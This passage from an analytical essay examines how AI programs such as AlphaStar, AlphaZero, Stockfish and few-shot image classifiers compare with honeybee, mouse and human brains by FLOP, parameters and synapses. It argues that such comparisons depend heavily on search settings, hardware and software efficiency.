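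Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of AlphaStar's 55 million parameters process the list of units, and that the list has 200 units. The network then uses each of those 5.5 million parameters 200 times per pass and the others once. One pass takes 2.3 × 10⁹ FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10⁸, and AlphaStar uses about 6 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, or half as much as a honeybee brain. If a third of the parameters process the list, AlphaStar uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or one and a half times as much as a honeybee brain.

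AlphaStar's training speed limits how far reuse can raise the count. Vinyals and colleagues trained each agent on 128 cores of Google's third-generation TPUs, chips built for neural networks, and these cores processed about 50,000 decisions a second. At full speed, one core performs roughly 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the 128 cores together could perform at most 1.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per decision. Training on a decision takes about three times as much computation as making it, because training also works back through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter. That leaves at most 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for a forward pass, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s at 2.7 decisions a second.

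AlphaStar thus uses between 1/40 and 11 times as much computation as a honeybee brain. The true figure is probably well inside these limits, since chips rarely run at full speed and the network reuses some of its parameters. Alexander's paraphrase of Cotra mentions the honeybee without giving a number of FLOP/s. The comparison is reasonable if it is only about computation, but it is loose. With the same neuron model, a fruit fly brain comes to about 10⁹ FLOP/s, so it would be hard to rule out that AlphaStar uses about as much computation as a fruit fly.

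Estimating AlphaStar's computation from the capacity of its hardware instead would have matched it to a very different animal. Each copy of AlphaStar ran on one high-end consumer graphics card in its games on the public server. Such cards could do about 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2019, nearly 800 times as much as a honeybee brain. The card must have been idle most of the time, or busy with work other than the network's arithmetic.

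The decision rate is also partly a choice. Vinyals and colleagues limited AlphaStar's actions to make its games with humans fair, and they tested other limits in a simplified setting with one map and less training. They compared the results using Elo ratings, which estimate playing strength from game results. AlphaStar rated 1,540 with the normal limit, 1,536 with half as many actions, 1,419 with a quarter and 1,145 with a tenth. Doubling the limit lowered the rating to 1,411, possibly because the program then spent its training on fast control of its units and learned fewer strategies. The limit applies to actions, not forward passes, but if halving the limit had also halved the number of forward passes, AlphaStar would have played almost equally well on half the computation.

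### AlphaZero at chess

AlphaZero's network takes in a chess position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. Shawul quotes DeepMind's description of the network in *A0 policy head ambiguity*, a post on a computer chess forum. The network starts with one convolutional layer, followed by 19 blocks of two convolutional layers each. Each layer has 256 three-by-three filters. The Chessprogramming wiki gives the same structure, and lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) give it for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor.

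Inside the network, each square of the board holds 256 numbers, one from each filter of the previous layer. A filter reads all 256 numbers on each of nine squares, so it needs 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 parameters. The rest is multiplication:

2,304 parameters × 256 filters = 590,000 parameters per layer

590,000 parameters × 38 layers = 22.4 million parameters

22.4 million parameters × 64 squares × 2 FLOP = 2.9 × 10⁹ FLOP

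The first layer and the layers that produce the move probabilities bring the total to about 23 million parameters and 3 × 10⁹ FLOP. Estimating FLOP as twice the number of parameters would have given only 5 × 10⁷. A filter centred on an edge square extends past the board, where the network fills in zeros. About a sixth of all the multiplications involve these zeros, so the exact FLOP count depends a little on whether one includes them.

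The number of positions per second comes from Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in 2018, a year after the preprint on the same program. They report that AlphaZero examines 60,000 chess positions a second. If each takes one forward pass:

3 × 10⁹ FLOP × 60,000 passes per second = 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

The preprint gives 80,000 positions a second, which would raise the result to 2.4 × 10¹⁴. Either figure may be slightly too high, because the program doesn't need its network to evaluate positions where the game is already over.

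The hardware's maximum speed provides a check on these numbers, because a count above it would mean that one of the inputs was wrong. AlphaZero played its matches on a machine with four first-generation TPUs, each of which can do about 9 × 10¹³ operations a second, or 3.7 × 10¹⁴ for all four. The count for AlphaZero is about half of this maximum at 60,000 positions a second and about two thirds at 80,000.

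The preprint's training figures provide another check. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to play 44 million games in nine hours. If each TPU played its own games, each game took 3.7 seconds. At 40 milliseconds a move, that is 92 moves, or 46 for each side, an ordinary length for a chess game. One TPU therefore examined 800 positions in 40 milliseconds, or 20,000 a second. Four TPUs would examine 80,000 a second, which matches the preprint's figure.

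Hardly any of this computation is floating-point arithmetic. First-generation TPUs multiply small whole numbers, because a trained network plays about as well with its parameters rounded off. Calling these operations FLOP is convenient and probably does little harm in a comparison with brains, because synapses don't do floating-point arithmetic either and estimates for brains range over four orders of magnitude.

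### Search is a setting

Most of AlphaZero's computation goes into tree search. The program builds a tree that starts from the current position and branches at each possible move. To add to the tree, it follows a path of moves down from the top. At each step it favours moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not tried often. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network once and uses the result to update its estimates of the moves that led there. After repeating this process enough times, it plays the move it has tried most often.

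Nothing in the trained network determines how many times is enough. The people who run AlphaZero decide, and they have chosen very different numbers:

| How AlphaZero plays | Positions per move | FLOP per move |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 1 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| In its training games | 800 | 2.4 × 10¹² |
| In the 2017 match, at one minute a move | 4.8 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| In the 2018 match, on the first move | 32 million | 10¹⁷ |

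The last row follows from the time limit in that match, which was three hours per game plus 15 seconds for each move. AlphaZero spent a twentieth of its remaining time on each move, so it had about nine minutes for the first. Choosing a move with the same 23 million parameters can therefore take anywhere from 3 × 10⁹ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, a more than ten-million-fold range. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing programs, AlphaGo Zero examined 1,600 positions per move in its training games. AlphaZero's designers halved that number.

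To compare these amounts with a brain, we have to convert them to rates, which for chess depend on how fast the program plays. At one move a second, AlphaZero uses 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s without search, about a quarter of the figure for a honeybee. With 800 positions per move, it uses 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, twice the highest estimate for a honeybee. If it searches for the whole second on its match hardware, it uses 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is within the range for a human brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

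Giving the program more time per move does not change the last figure. AlphaZero's FLOP/s depend on the hardware if it searches until its time runs out, and on the pace of the game if it stops after a fixed number of positions. If it made one move a minute without search, it would use 5 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, less than 1/200 of the figure for a honeybee.

AlphaZero without any search is arguably not AlphaZero, since search is a large part of what makes it strong. When DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero at Go, its network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A comparison meant to cover the program that beat the champions has to include some search.

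But no particular amount of computation has to be included. In Silver and colleagues' 2018 article, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. At shogi, it won 46% of its games against the champion program Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's time. A hundredth of AlphaZero's usual computation, spread over its opponent's thinking time, is about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is below the range for a human brain.

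More training can also replace search. Andy Jones measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained many programs like AlphaZero to play Hex on boards of up to nine by nine. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the computation during play, down to a minimum of one position examined per move.

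The rate in chess is probably not exactly the same. If it were, AlphaZero with a hundred times as much training could match its original strength on about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which is within the honeybee's range. Two programs that play equally well would then correspond in computation to an insect and a human, because one had more training. Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also vary the computation they use per answer, since each extra word takes another forward pass.

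The size of the network is adjustable too. Leela Chess Zero is a public project that builds chess networks largely on AlphaZero's design. Its *Neural network topology* lists typical networks from 10 blocks with 128 filters to 24 blocks with 320. By the method used above for AlphaZero, the smallest takes about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP per position and the largest about 6 × 10⁹, fifteen times as much. A smaller network evaluates each position less accurately but can evaluate more positions in the same time, so the best size depends on how much search the program will do.

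The inference compute of a trained program therefore depends on how it is run. Saying that a program computes as much as some animal means little without specifying the hardware, the pace of play and the amount of search. At one move a second, AlphaZero uses 60,000 times as much compute with search as without it. A brain can vary its activity too, but a honeybee could not supply the energy to fire its neurons 60,000 times as often.

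### Matching parameters to synapses

Comparing parameters with synapses avoids these complications. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, estimated that AlphaStar had about 10⁸ parameters, a tenth as many as the billion synapses in a honeybee's brain. He thought this put AlphaStar's abilities in perspective, because opponents could sometimes trick it into repeating the same stupid mistake, and insects can be tricked in the same way.

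His figure is close to the full network's 139 million parameters, which is a seventh of the bee's synapse count. AlphaStar uses 55 million parameters in play, an eighteenth of the bee's count. It isn't obvious which number to use. The smaller one covers everything that affects how AlphaStar acts, but the bee's synapse count also includes whatever the bee needs for learning.

Counting parameters has two advantages. A network stores what it has learned in its parameters, and neuroscientists think an animal stores much of what it learns in the strengths of its synapses. The parameter count also doesn't depend on the speed of the hardware or how long the program searches. AlphaZero has 23 million parameters whether it examines one position or 32 million.

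Counting parameters is flawed because it ignores the computation used in search. AlphaZero has about a fortieth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses, but in a match it uses as much computation as 14,000 honeybees.

The count of 23 million parameters also doesn't reflect how many times the network uses each parameter within a pass. A convolutional layer applies the same parameters at each of the board's 64 squares. A brain has no obvious way to apply one synapse in 64 places, so it would need a separate synapse for each. If AlphaZero's network had a separate connection for every square, it would have about 1.5 billion connections, slightly more than a honeybee has synapses. That number is probably better than 23 million for comparing the network's wiring with a brain's.

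The choice of quantity changes the matching animal considerably:

| Program | What is counted | Amount | Matching animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Parameters used in play | 5.5 × 10⁷ | 1/18 of a honeybee |
| AlphaStar | FLOP/s, simple count | 3 × 10⁸ | 1/40 of a honeybee |
| AlphaStar | FLOP/s, upper limit from training speed | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 11 honeybees |
| AlphaZero | Parameters | 2.3 × 10⁷ | 1/40 of a honeybee |
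| AlphaZero | Connections, without sharing | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 1.5 honeybees |
| AlphaZero | FLOP/s, no search, one move a second | 3 × 10⁹ | 1/4 of a honeybee |
| AlphaZero | FLOP/s, 800 positions, one move a second | 2.4 × 10¹² | Roughly a mouse |
| AlphaZero | FLOP/s, full search | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1/5 of a human |

The mouse has a trillion synapses. At the central values used for the bee, these synapses account for 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and the mouse's neurons would add some more. The human figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range. Matching programs to animals by training compute would require yet another set of animals.

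The choice of brain estimate can change which animal a program is comparable to as much as the program's settings can. The 2019 forum post *On AI and Compute* placed systems like AlphaZero at about the level of a blackbird. It started from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a human brain and scaled this down by the number of neurons in the cortex, which gave a blackbird about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to the 1.8 × 10¹⁴ worked out above for AlphaZero in a match. But the post also recommended 10¹³ FLOP/s as a reasonable figure for the human brain. With that figure, a blackbird has only 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and AlphaZero in a match would use as much computation as eighteen human brains.

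Matching AlphaStar to an animal by FLOP/s gives a similar answer to matching its parameters to synapses, which may make the honeybee comparison look more reliable than it is. The two methods agree because AlphaStar's computation per parameter happens to be close to the central estimate of a bee brain's computation per synapse. On the simple count, AlphaStar uses about 5 FLOP/s per parameter, and the estimate for the bee works out to 13 FLOP/s per synapse. AlphaZero uses nearly 8 million FLOP/s per parameter in a match. A forecaster who had started with AlphaZero would have matched it to an insect by parameters and to something approaching a person by FLOP/s.

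## Chess at the same strength on far less computation

Chess ratings let researchers compare how much computation different programs need to reach the same strength. Later software reached Kasparov's level on a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computation. This weakens the support that Kasparov's match against Deep Blue gave to Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power.

### Deep Blue on a scale of animals

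Moravec's 1998 chart *MIPS and megabytes* places computers, chess machines and animals on one scale of computing power and memory. Moravec rated each entry by the power of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. He had drawn a forerunner of the chart in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), with a bee just below a Cray supercomputer.

The 1998 chart's caption rates Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only about 1,000 MIPS for general-purpose work. The difference comes from its chess chips, which Feng-hsiung Hsu designed and described in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors and 480 of these chips. Each chip has separate circuits for generating moves, scoring positions and controlling the search, and it processes a position in about 10 ticks of its clock. An ordinary processor would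 need up to 40,000 instructions to do the same. A chip that examines 2.5 million positions a second therefore does the work of a computer running up to 100 billion instructions a second, although its clock ticks only 20 to 25 million times a second. The chips are useless for other jobs, such as sorting a list of names, which only the 30 ordinary processors could do.

The figure of 3 million MIPS depends on how many instructions examining one position is assumed to take. Slides from the chip-design conference Hot Chips rate one Deep Blue chip as equivalent to 25 to 100 billion instructions a second, or 10,000 to 40,000 per position. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second in practice, so its speed was equivalent to between 2 and 8 million MIPS.

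Scaling up from the retina, Moravec estimated the human brain at 100 million MIPS, about 30 times Deep Blue's rating for chess. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to the strange problems of chess at 1/30 efficiency. If so, Kasparov was using about 3 million MIPS for chess, the same as Deep Blue, and their close match supported the retina method. In *Agony to ecstasy* (1998), the caption to another chart, Moravec added that hardly anyone else could use a brain that efficiently for chess.

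### Could the match have counted against the estimate?

The argument rests on a simple equation:

machine's computing power = brain's computing power × the player's efficiency

Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got 1/30 by dividing the machine's computing power in the match by the brain's, as estimated with the retina method, and then judged the answer plausible.

It is hard to think of figures that Moravec could not have explained. If a 30,000 MIPS machine had beaten Kasparov, Kasparov's efficiency would have been about 1/3,000, which is also believable for a brain that evolved to do other things. Moravec could also have explained a much lower estimate of the brain's power. In 1978, he thought that about a million PDP-10s would match a human. The PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI research, ran at roughly 1 MIPS. By that estimate, Deep Blue had three times the computing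 power of a human brain, and Moravec could have said that its program was wasteful.

If a machine far above 100 million MIPS had kept losing to Kasparov, the brain would have seemed more powerful than Moravec thought. Even then, he could reasonably have put some of the blame on the software. The 1996 version of Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games, but by then he had found its weaknesses, and he won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed was not enough. His team could have made the system two to four times faster for the rematch by improving its software, but chose to work on its knowledge of chess instead.

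The choice of chess also favoured Moravec's view that computing power sets the pace of AI. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess because they thought progress there depended on computing power, and had worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. Moravec replied that they had made a giant mistake, because most human intuition is unconscious and takes enormous computation as well as knowledge. In the same exchange, Sandberg asked how much algorithms matter, but Moravec did not give a number in his reply.

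### Slowing down Stockfish

*Measuring hardware overhang*, a forum post from August 2020, describes an experiment with the chess program Stockfish 8 that measured how well a modern program would play on old computers. "Hardware overhang" means existing computing power that current software uses poorly.

A slower computer examines fewer positions in the same thinking time, so the experimenter simulated older computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8 could examine. The program played 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs with known ratings. Its rating was about 3,400 Elo at the speed of modern hardware and about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 PC. It dropped to 2,850, Kasparov's level, at about 68 MIPS, roughly the speed of a 486 PC from 1994.

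A follow-up from July 2021, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, set out the method in more detail. It starts from a published rating of 3,302 for Stockfish 8 on a particular processor at 22.5 seconds a move, enough time for 17.5 million positions. The experimenter then halved the thinking time again and again, and had each version play the next slower one to measure the drop in strength:

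| Positions per move | Elo |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 546,000 | 3,097 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. The first halving, from 17.5 million positions, lowered Stockfish's rating by only 14 points, while the last, down to 4,300, lowered it by 335. So even within one program, skill does not rise by a fixed amount with each unit of computation.

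By interpolation from these results, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level when it searches about 83,000 positions a move. Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion a move, nearly 500,000 times as many. Kasparov looked at far fewer than either. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 magazine article, describes the 1996 machine's 100 million moves a second as a 33-million-to-one advantage, which implies that Kasparov considered about three a second.

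Chess programs save computation mainly by not looking at bad moves. Deep Blue used alpha-beta pruning, which skips the remaining replies to a move once it finds one that refutes it. Hsu estimates that this made Deep Blue's search up to 40 billion times faster than examining every line to the same depth. Stockfish goes further and stops searching lines early if they merely look unpromising.

### How far to trust the 68 MIPS

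The count of positions is more reliable than the conversion to MIPS. The first post puts the error in its estimates of computation at perhaps 20%, and certainly below 50%, which now looks optimistic. The experimenter's full list of MIPS values matches, number for number, the follow-up's list of positions per move in thousands, so the 68.3 MIPS figure may partly result from a mix-up of units. The follow-up recommends measuring positions per second directly, and changes the year of the hardware that reaches Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997.

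Another conversion uses a Pentium processor rated at 282 MIPS, which examines about 5,600 positions a second with Stockfish 9, the version after Stockfish 8, or one position per 50,000 instructions. At that rate, examining 83,000 positions in 22.5 seconds takes 185 MIPS. Examining them over three minutes, about the time allowed per move in the 1997 match, takes only 23 MIPS. Moravec's own ratings of computers give a similar answer. *Power and Presence* (1998) rates a 1995 PC at 30 MIPS, and a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 can run Stockfish 8 at nearly 3,000 Elo with 22.5 seconds a move.

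| Conversion | MIPS for Kasparov's level | Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| The 2020 post | 68 | 44,000 |
| Pentium benchmark, 22.5 seconds a move | 185 | 16,000 |
| Pentium benchmark, three minutes a move | 23 | 130,000 |
| Moravec's rating of a 1995 PC | Under 30 | Over 100,000 |

The experiment favored the old computers by letting Stockfish use a gigabyte of memory at every speed, when almost no PC had that much in 1994. But nobody had tuned the program for such slow machines, which put them at a disadvantage.

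"Kasparov's level" is also an inference, because the ratings come from games between programs, and people can find weaknesses that other programs miss. Hsu recalls that David Levy, an International Master, beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984 although the two were of comparable strength. Even if Stockfish needed a 250-point margin to be sure of matching Kasparov, it would have to search about eight times as many positions as it does to reach 2,800 Elo, and Deep Blue would still have used thousands of times as much computation.

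### From thousands of retinas to less than one

With the first post's figure, the calculation is:

3,000,000 MIPS ÷ 68 MIPS ≈ 44,000

On Moravec's scale, a retina or a honeybee rates 1,000 MIPS and a housefly 100. In 1997, playing chess at the world champion's level took as much computation as 3,000 retinas, or 3% of a human brain. Because the software has improved, Stockfish 8 can play at the same strength with a fifteenth of the computation of a retina, or two thirds that of a housefly.

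Only part of this reduction is progress since 1997. Deep Blue's computing figure counts the instructions an ordinary computer would need to imitate its chips, and its search was inefficient even for its time. When *Measuring hardware overhang* compares Stockfish 8 with the best PC programs of earlier years, the reduction is a factor of 100 to 1,000.

The chart rates each entry by the smallest computer that could mimic its behaviour. If the behaviour is champion-level chess, a program written two decades after Deep Blue showed that this computer could be much smaller than Deep Blue, which lowers Deep Blue's place on the chart. The animals are rated the same way: according to *AI's Sudden Boil*, another of Moravec's captions, each marks the least computing power that could produce similarly complex behaviour. A more efficient program for finding flowers and flying home would therefore lower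 the honeybee's rating, even though the bee had not changed.

The new figure also changes Kasparov's efficiency from 1/30 to about 1/1,500,000. Moravec could accept this and keep his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain, because nothing else in his argument determines the efficiency. The match was therefore a weak test of the retina method.

Computation limits how well a given algorithm can play. Stockfish 8 plays at about 1,900 Elo when it can examine only 4,300 positions a move, and it needs to examine more to play better. However, different algorithms can have very different levels of skill with the same amount of computation.

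*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) traces chess programs from 1957 to 2019, while the computing power they used grew a hundred-million-fold. Each tenfold increase went with 242 more Elo points, and differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength. By that trend, a program with 1/44,000 of Deep Blue's computation should play about 1,100 points worse, at roughly 1,700, but Stockfish 8 plays at 2,850 with that amount. The trend overstates the loss because software and hardware improved over the same years, so a trend fitted to hardware alone also includes much of what software contributed.

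John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had made a similar objection to Moravec in 1976. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. He also doubted that the ideas of the time would be adequate even with a billion times the power. He seems to have been about right for chess, though that doesn't settle whether he was right about intelligence in general. By Moravec's account, the largest scientific computers of 1978 were about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10, or around 100 MIPS. By most of the conversions above, that speed would have been enough for Stockfish 8 to play like Kasparov, if those computers had had enough memory.

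### Neural networks without search

Recent neural networks also reach the same strength on far less computation, and theirs is measured in FLOP, which makes it easier to compare with the estimates for a bee. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tests networks that choose a move without tree search. Some run once and play the move with the highest probability. Others run once for each legal move, about 20 times on average, and pick the move that leads to the best position. The last column assumes one move a second and uses the central estimate for a honeybee, 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

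| Network | Passes per move | Elo | FLOP per move | Honeybees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, 191 million parameters | 1 | 2,374 | 7.6 × 10⁹ | 0.6 |
| Chessformer, same network | About 20 | 2,466 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 12 |
| Older Leela network, 195 million parameters | 1 | 2,096 | 1.25 × 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| DeepMind network from 2024, 270 million parameters | About 20 | 2,299 | 4.3 × 10¹¹ | 33 |

Chessformer on a single pass plays slightly better than the DeepMind network with about 1/56 of the computation. It uses about as much computation as half a honeybee brain, while the DeepMind network uses as much as 33 honeybee brains. Most of the reduction comes from running the network once instead of 20 times. The rest comes from a network that needs less computation per run, with a design based on how chess pieces move. In a test on smaller networks, a network with this feature matched an ordinary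 one using about 60% of the computation.

Search can make up for a very small network. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a network of 6.3 million parameters in two and a half days on eight graphics chips. Nearly all its parameters are in convolutional layers, so one pass takes roughly 8 × 10⁸ FLOP.

| Searches per move | Elo | Approximate FLOP per move |
|---|---|---|
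| None | 1,658 | 8 × 10⁸ |
| 100 | 2,456 | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 8 × 10¹³ |

At one move a second, the same network would use a sixteenth as much computation as a honeybee brain if it didn't search, and about 60 times as much as a honeybee brain with 1,000 searches. The largest search takes an estimated five seconds or less.

Size alone is also a poor guide to strength. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained networks of 210 million parameters, mostly on games between people, and the strongest reached 1,890 Elo without search. Chessformer, which learned from games that Leela Chess Zero played against itself with search, is slightly smaller but rated nearly 500 points higher. The two ratings come from different opponents, though, and such differences matter a good deal. The DeepMind network rated 2,299 in the table reached 2,895 in fast games on the website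 Lichess, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). The same paper gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, both running as full programs with search.

People still make loose comparisons between chess models and animals. In LLM-course's *Play Chess like a Honey Bee* exercise, students build a chess model with fewer than a million parameters because a honeybee has about a million neurons. If parameters correspond to synapses instead, as in the comparison with AlphaStar, such a model is about a thousandth the size of a bee's brain.

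### An average over many tasks

A defender of animal comparisons can answer that a brain also runs one particular algorithm, which did not evolve for chess. Kasparov's brain has to see, walk, talk and remember faces, and only a small part of it can be much use in chess. Special-purpose programs may need vastly less computation than a brain for any one task, but their advantage might be much smaller across all the tasks a brain performs, because no single trick helps with everything.

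Results from general-purpose AI give this reply some support. OpenAI's o3 won an exhibition tournament for general language models in August 2025, and Chessdom (2025) reported its estimated human rating as 1,686. That is close to the rating of Braun's tiny network without search, although the scales differ and o3 must have used far more computation per move, since it writes out its reasoning. AIcrowd's *Challenge Summary & Winner Announcement* describes a later contest for language models trained on chess, in which the best entry won 97% of its games on the test suite, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a low setting won 1%. A general system can play chess inefficiently and still use computation efficiently across everything it does, and the same may be true of a person.

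But this defence fits AlphaStar badly, because AlphaStar can use all its computation on StarCraft, while a honeybee's brain has to run a whole animal. If the comparison holds only on average over many tasks, it needs a program that performs many tasks, a list of those tasks and a way of weighting them. Different lists would give different averages. Software has also improved in fields other than chess, as the 44-fold saving in training image-recognition programs shows, so a ratio between programs and brains would apply only to the programs of a particular year.

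## Bees and image classifiers tested on a similar task

Honeybees have no task in common with AlphaStar, but they can learn to sort pictures, as image-recognition networks can. In her 2020 report, Cotra supported her method by claiming that computer vision models are about as capable as bees at visual tasks and use a similar amount of computation. In 2021 Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify this general impression. Shor looked for a task that bees and vision models had both attempted, compared their accuracy, and estimated how many FLOP each uses per picture. By this estimate, the bee uses about a thousand times more computation. The ratio depends on several guesses, one of which is badly wrong.

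### Choosing the task

Arithmetic would have been an easy task to compare but a useless one, because human brains did not evolve to add six-digit numbers and are very inefficient at it. On Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the human brain, a person who takes two seconds to add two such numbers uses 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, while a computer uses one. This difference doesn't mean that a machine could do a person's job with a quadrillionth of the brain's computation.

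A task that evolution did prepare the animal for has the opposite problem. The animal may be born with much of the necessary knowledge, and nobody can check how much, whereas researchers know exactly which images a network has seen. As a middle ground between these extremes, Shor chose few-shot classification, which means sorting new images into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. Researchers call a task with five categories and one example of each "five-way one-shot". Few-shot classification also has some bearing on powerful AI, because a system that could learn any new job from a few examples could have large effects without separate training for each job. Shor admitted that this theoretical case was not very strong, and chose the task mainly because people had already tested both bees and networks on it.

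### Bees in a maze

Shaowu Zhang and colleagues at the Australian National University published the bee results in 2004. Their maze had three chambers in a row. At the entrance, a bee saw a sample picture printed on a disc 18 centimetres across and flew through a hole in its centre. From the second chamber, it could see through a transparent wall to four more discs at the far end of the third. Each disc had a tube at its centre, and the tube in the matching disc led to sugar water. The researchers counted the first tube a bee landed on as its choice.

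The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems or landscapes. During training, the bees only had to find the one disc out of four that was identical to the sample. The researchers changed the sample and shuffled the discs every ten minutes, so remembering where the sugar had been didn't help. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. With two new sets of pictures, they chose correctly 62% and 61% of the time.

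In the hardest tests, none of the four discs was identical to the sample. A bee that had just flown through one landscape had to pick out a different landscape, which nobody had trained it to do. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, even with a set of pictures that was new to them. They could also match colour pictures with grey versions. When all the discs carried the same picture, the bees chose at random, although only one disc had sugar behind it, so smell doesn't explain the results.

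Zhang and colleagues also tested whether bees could tell apart pictures from the same category, such as two landscapes. In a separate maze, bees learned to choose between two such pictures and were right 63% to 78% of the time, against 50% by chance. So the bees treated as alike some pictures that they could tell apart. The researchers thought that the bees might compare simple properties, such as the symmetry of a flower or the strong horizontal edge of a horizon, which doesn't require a concept of "landscape".

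The bees scored about 60% on everything, which is odd because finding an identical picture ought to be easier than finding a similar one. Shor thought the pictures looked too small to the bees. Shor estimated that a bee's eye has a resolution of about 100 × 100 pixels, and that each disc took up only about 20 × 20 of them when seen from the second chamber. At that size, the two kinds of flower would be hard to tell apart.

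The estimate could be wrong in either direction. *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a bumblebee has about 5,500 of the small units that make up a compound eye. That corresponds to a grid of about 75 × 75. If honeybees are similar, each disc covered only 15 × 15 pixels. But the bees could fly up to a disc and look at it more closely before landing.

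### A network for similar pictures

Shor needed a network that worked on equally coarse images, and used one from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019). It was tested on CIFAR-FS, a standard collection of 100 categories, each with 600 images of 32 × 32 pixels. A ResNet-12 convolutional network turns each image into a long list of numbers, and a simple classifier, fitted afresh for each task, separates the lists by category. Lee and colleagues trained the network on 80 of the categories and tested it on the other 20. It got 72.8% right on five-way one-shot tasks, where chance would give 20%.

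The bees chose among four pictures and the network among five, so Shor converted the bees' score. The conversion treats a classifier as a set of yes-or-no detectors, one for each category, that all make mistakes at the same rate, so a fifth category adds another detector that can respond wrongly. If ties are settled at random, detectors that err 21% of the time score 60% with four categories and 54% with five. Shor's version gives about 55%. A cruder method, which assumes the bee knows the answer on 47% of its visits and guesses on the rest, gives 57%, so the conversion makes little difference.

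The network was still much more accurate than the bees. Shor chose it because it had the lowest accuracy on a public list of CIFAR-FS results, which ranged from about 70% to 90%. Shor suspected that the bees were given somewhat harder pictures, and accounting for that would narrow the gap.

### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

Shor estimated the network's cost by scaling down ResNet-18, a similar network with 18 layers that needs about 5 × 10⁸ FLOP for an image of 112 × 112 pixels:

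5 × 10⁸ FLOP × (12 ÷ 18 layers) × (32 ÷ 112)² ≈ 3 × 10⁷ FLOP

Shor's own figure, 2 × 10⁷, is slightly lower. For the bee, Shor took a third of the whole-brain estimate of 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and assumed that a choice takes five seconds:

4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

Dividing one by the other gives 1,000.

Shor noted that it would be more accurate to count the network's operations directly, but did not know how. The method used above for AlphaZero works here too. The network has four blocks, each with three main convolutional layers and a small shortcut connection, and it halves the width and height of the image after each block:

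| Filters per layer | Size of the image | Parameters | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 × 32 | 76,000 | 77 million |
| 160 | 16 × 16 | 563,000 | 144 million |
| 320 | 8 × 8 | 2.4 million | 151 million |
| 640 | 4 × 4 | 9.4 million | 151 million |

That makes 523 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, or about 10⁹ FLOP. *12 mJ per Class On-Device Online Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Wibowo, Cioflan and colleagues, 2024) gives almost the same count, 525 million, for a ResNet-12 on images of this size. Shor's estimate was therefore about 50 times too low, and correcting only that error reduces the ratio from 1,000 to 20.

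The scaling failed because it assumed the two networks differ only in depth and image size. This ResNet-12 has fewer layers than ResNet-18, but they are wider. According to *Constrained Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (2022), it has 12.4 million parameters, more than ResNet-18. ResNet-18 also shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height before most of the computation, while ResNet-12 starts at full size. The starting figure of 5 × 10⁸ also probably counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation.

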